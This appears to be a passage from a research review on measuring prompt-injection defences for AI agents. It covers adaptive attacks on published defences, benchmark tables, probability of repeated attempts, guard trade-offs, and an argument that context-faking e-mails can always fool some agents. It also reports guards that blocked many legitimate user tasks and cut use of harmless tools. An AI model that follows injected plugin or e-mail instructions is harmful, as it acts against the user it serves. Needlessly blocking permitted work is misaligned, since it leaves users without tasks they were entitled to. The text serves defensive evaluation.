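A run can do harm even when the attack fails. In one experiment in *Weighing the Envelope*, the assistant could complete the user's task only by using a malicious tool. The inspection label cut successful attacks from 100% to 1.7%. But in 76.1% of the labelled runs, sensitive data ended up in the conversation or on disk, sometimes because the model came across it while inspecting the tool. The attacker didn't receive this data, so the runs don't count as successful attacks.

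### Attackers who adapt

A static test replays a fixed set of attack texts, often taken from earlier work. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and revises the text until it works. A malicious plugin's author can easily do this by installing the same framework and testing descriptions on it in private.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers used automated, adaptive attacks, which generated candidate texts and refined the most promising ones based on the defence's responses. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, which marks outside text, had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.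 For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who together beat every defence they faced.

The attackers had advantages that a plugin's author may lack, including large amounts of computing power and, for some filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. All 12 defences depend on how a model reacts to the attacker's text. None enforces a fixed set of permissions in code, so the results don't measure how well such permissions would resist attacks.

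*APEX* (2026) reports adaptive tests of defences for tools, MCP servers and skills. All the tests used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ran each attack method on the cases where it could be used.

| Where the attack arrives | Defence | ASR, original attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | None | 41.0% | 86.3% |
| Tool results | MELON | 12.5% | 29.5% |
| Tool results | CaMeL | 10.8% | 26.3% |
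| MCP tool descriptions | None | 31.9% | 53.8% |
| MCP tool descriptions | ClawGuard | 15.6% | 39.6% |
| MCP tool descriptions | MCPGuard | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Skills | None | 22.7% | 47.7% |
| Skills | Dynamic Guardian | 6.8% | 34.1% |
| Skills | TaskShield | 0% | 2.3% |
| All three | APEX | 0% | 0% |

Adaptive attacks on ClawGuard succeeded more often than the original attacks did with no defence. The attack success rate against CaMeL more than doubled, although CaMeL enforces its plan in code. Part of that increase may be because CaMeL trusts the tool list, where this benchmark puts the attacker's tools beside legitimate ones.

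APEX, the researchers' own system, turns the user's request into a contract before the assistant reads any outside text. The contract specifies the permitted actions and where their inputs may come from. Its attack success rates of zero are impressive, but the researchers used three existing attack methods and did not design one to target the contract. Nasr and colleagues criticise this practice because a general-purpose attack may miss a weakness specific to one defence.

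There is little other evidence on how well defences enforced outside the model resist adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defence and found that the attack success rate fell from 4.2% with a static attack to 2.6% with an adaptive one. A well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, so either the difference is due to chance or the adaptive attack was weak.

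### Many attempts and few trials

Even a low rate can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1.5% per attempt, 100 attempts give

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

or a 78% chance. In the public competition that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes, several common strategies each succeeded in 3.4% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need only about 20 independent attempts for an even chance of success. A plugin's author can get many attempts without any extra work, because every assistant that loads the plugin reads the description.

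Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose 1.5% of an attacker's texts always work and the others never do. The average rate is still 1.5%, but sending one randomly chosen text 100 times has only a 1.5% chance of success. Most attacks probably fall between these extremes, since Han found that a model could refuse in one run and comply in the next with exactly the same context.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Within three attempts, DTap-Red succeeded on over 85% of customer-record tasks, whereas independent attempts at its initial success rate of 37% would have reached 75%.

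A result of zero also leaves room for doubt. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for the true rate, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no successes in 200 trials, the true rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, 100 more attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. The percentages for adaptive skill attacks in *APEX* fit a sample of 44 cases. With that sample size, APEX's zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 7%, and TaskShield's 2.3% would be one successful attack, too small a difference to show that APEX is safer. These upper limits also assume that future attacks resemble those in the test, but an adaptive attacker will try to make them different.

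### What the assistant can still do

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested guards for an assistant running a small model specialised in security. The guards checked tool outputs and any changes the assistant was about to make. The test used 32 AgentDojo tasks, each run once without an attack and twice with one.

| Guard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
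| A fast classifier built into the model | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
| The same model, generating its judgement as text | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |

Both guards reduced attacks, but the attacks column does not show that the user lost 10 of the 23 tasks, or 43%, with the fast classifier. Stopping the assistant at random in 43% of runs would also have reduced attacks, from 16 to about 9, so part of the classifier's benefit may come from interrupting work. The slower guard stopped more attacks and lost only one task. A third guard, which searched for fixed text patterns, stopped every attack, but the assistant completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

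Blocking a malicious text can also remove information the user needs. In another of Mayoral-Vilches's tests, each attack was in a source that also contained facts the user had asked for. With a larger model from the same family, the guard blocked 145 of 165 attacks. Runs in which the assistant requested extra tools fell from 11 to 3, but completed tasks fell from 154 to 17.

Task completion rates can hide the fact that an assistant has stopped using an honest plugin. In *Weighing the Envelope*, adding the inspection label to a harmless tool cut the tool's use from 92.8% to 51.7% of runs, but the assistant completed almost as many tasks as before because it used system commands instead. The assistant would have no such substitute for a plugin that did something it couldn't do itself.

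A defence can have a low attack success rate and high utility and still be weak. In the static AgentDojo test in *APEX*, two simple defences, Tool Filter and Spotlighting, each let through 0.16% of attacks. Tool Filter, which limits the tools available for a task, reduced utility from 88.7% to 21.7%, while Spotlighting raised it to 94.9%. Yet Nasr and colleagues beat Spotlighting more than 95% of the time.

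### When a defence can't avoid both errors

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that some of these trade-offs are unavoidable. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the people involved, the kind of information and the conditions under which they share it. They apply the same test to an assistant's actions. An attacker can then succeed by lying about the context, without writing anything that looks like a command.

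For example, an e-mail asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. If that is true, the assistant should process the request. If the sender invented the approval, it should not. Suppose that the assistant has exactly the same information in both situations, and let p be the probability that it acts. Then

- the probability of carrying out the attack is p, and
- the probability of blocking the legitimate request is 1 − p.

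The two probabilities always add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training can change p, but it can't make both errors rare.

The proof is simple, but it applies only when someone has specified which actions are appropriate, the attacker can create the false situation, and no available check can distinguish it from the true one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that such pairs of situations exist for every assistant. They expect such pairs to become more common as assistants work with less supervision, and they acknowledge that a trusted check, such as a signature or a question to the user, can remove the ambiguity.

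In their experiments, a model wrote e-mails to make an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply the user had not authorised, often by inventing an earlier message from the user. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original e-mails. However, the assistant was instructed to act without asking the user, which ruled out an obvious way to check.

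The theorem also covers defences enforced outside the model, because it applies to any rule for turning information into actions. Code that refuses every refund based on an e-mail blocks false approvals, but it also blocks true ones. The theorem therefore implies that when nobody can check the crucial fact, such a defence can be secure only by blocking some legitimate actions. It doesn't imply that attackers can break the defence.

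Frameworks can often avoid that problem because they have information that isn't in the text. A framework has a record of which messages the user typed, so it can reject an invented quotation from the user even if the wording is perfect. In the weather attack, it can check whether the user has allowed the plugin to give instructions about private files. A false forecast is harder to detect without a second source.

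Users can also supply missing information by stating their rules. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a colleague's message asked for an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% and 0%, respectively.

### A test that could credit the framework

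To credit a framework with trust calibration, researchers would have to show that it makes the assistant follow unauthorised plugin instructions less often while still following authorised ones. If F is the share of instructions that the assistant follows, a simple measure is the gap

G = F(authorised) − F(unauthorised)

An assistant that obeys every plugin has a gap of zero, and so does one that ignores them all. A perfectly calibrated assistant would have a gap of 100 points.

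*Weighing the Envelope* provides a rough example, using tool calls in place of instructions. When a harmless tool and a similar malicious one were both available, the assistant called the harmless one in 82.8% of runs and the malicious one in 82.2%. With the inspection label on the tool descriptions, the figures were 38.3% and 2.2%. The label helped the assistant distinguish between the tools, widening the gap from less than one point to 36, but it also cut use of the harmless tool by more than half.

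A full test could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose several models and one framework, and keep everything fixed except one mechanism, such as source labels or a check on permissions. They run each case with the mechanism on and off. For a label, they also try meaningless text of the same length.
2. They write plugins in pairs that differ by a single instruction, one harmless and one malicious. They also test some identical instructions under two sets of user rules, one that permits the action and one that forbids it, as Schmotz and colleagues did with skills.
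3. They start with a fixed set of attacks, then let an attacker refine them separately against each version of the framework, with the same number of attempts.
4. They record all four outcomes, the tasks completed and whether the assistant still uses the harmless plugins.

Researchers should measure harm by what actually happened. Singh and Srinivasa planted a new secret for every run and searched for it in the requests that reached their test servers, without relying on the defence's own log. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that a fully reproducible test can still report an outcome that depends partly on the label researchers gave each condition. Researchers should also check which part of a defence produced a result. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) corrects an earlier version that presented the results of one component, a set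 of rules, as those of the complete system.

| Effect of switching the mechanism on | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The assistant follows fewer unauthorised instructions and as many authorised ones | Better trust calibration |
| It follows fewer of both, and also refuses more risky requests from the user | General caution |
| Meaningless text of the same length has the same effect | The extra text matters, but not what it says |
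| Fixed attacks fail, but refined ones succeed | The defence recognises familiar wording |

Such a test would need about 750 independent trials with the mechanism on and another 750 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as OpenClaw's seven-point advantage over the OpenAI SDK with GPT-5.2. Using the same cases in both conditions could reduce that number. Repeated runs of only a few cases would add much less information than the same number of independent trials. Researchers could then add the mechanism to a second framework to find out whether it works on its own or depends on other features of the first.
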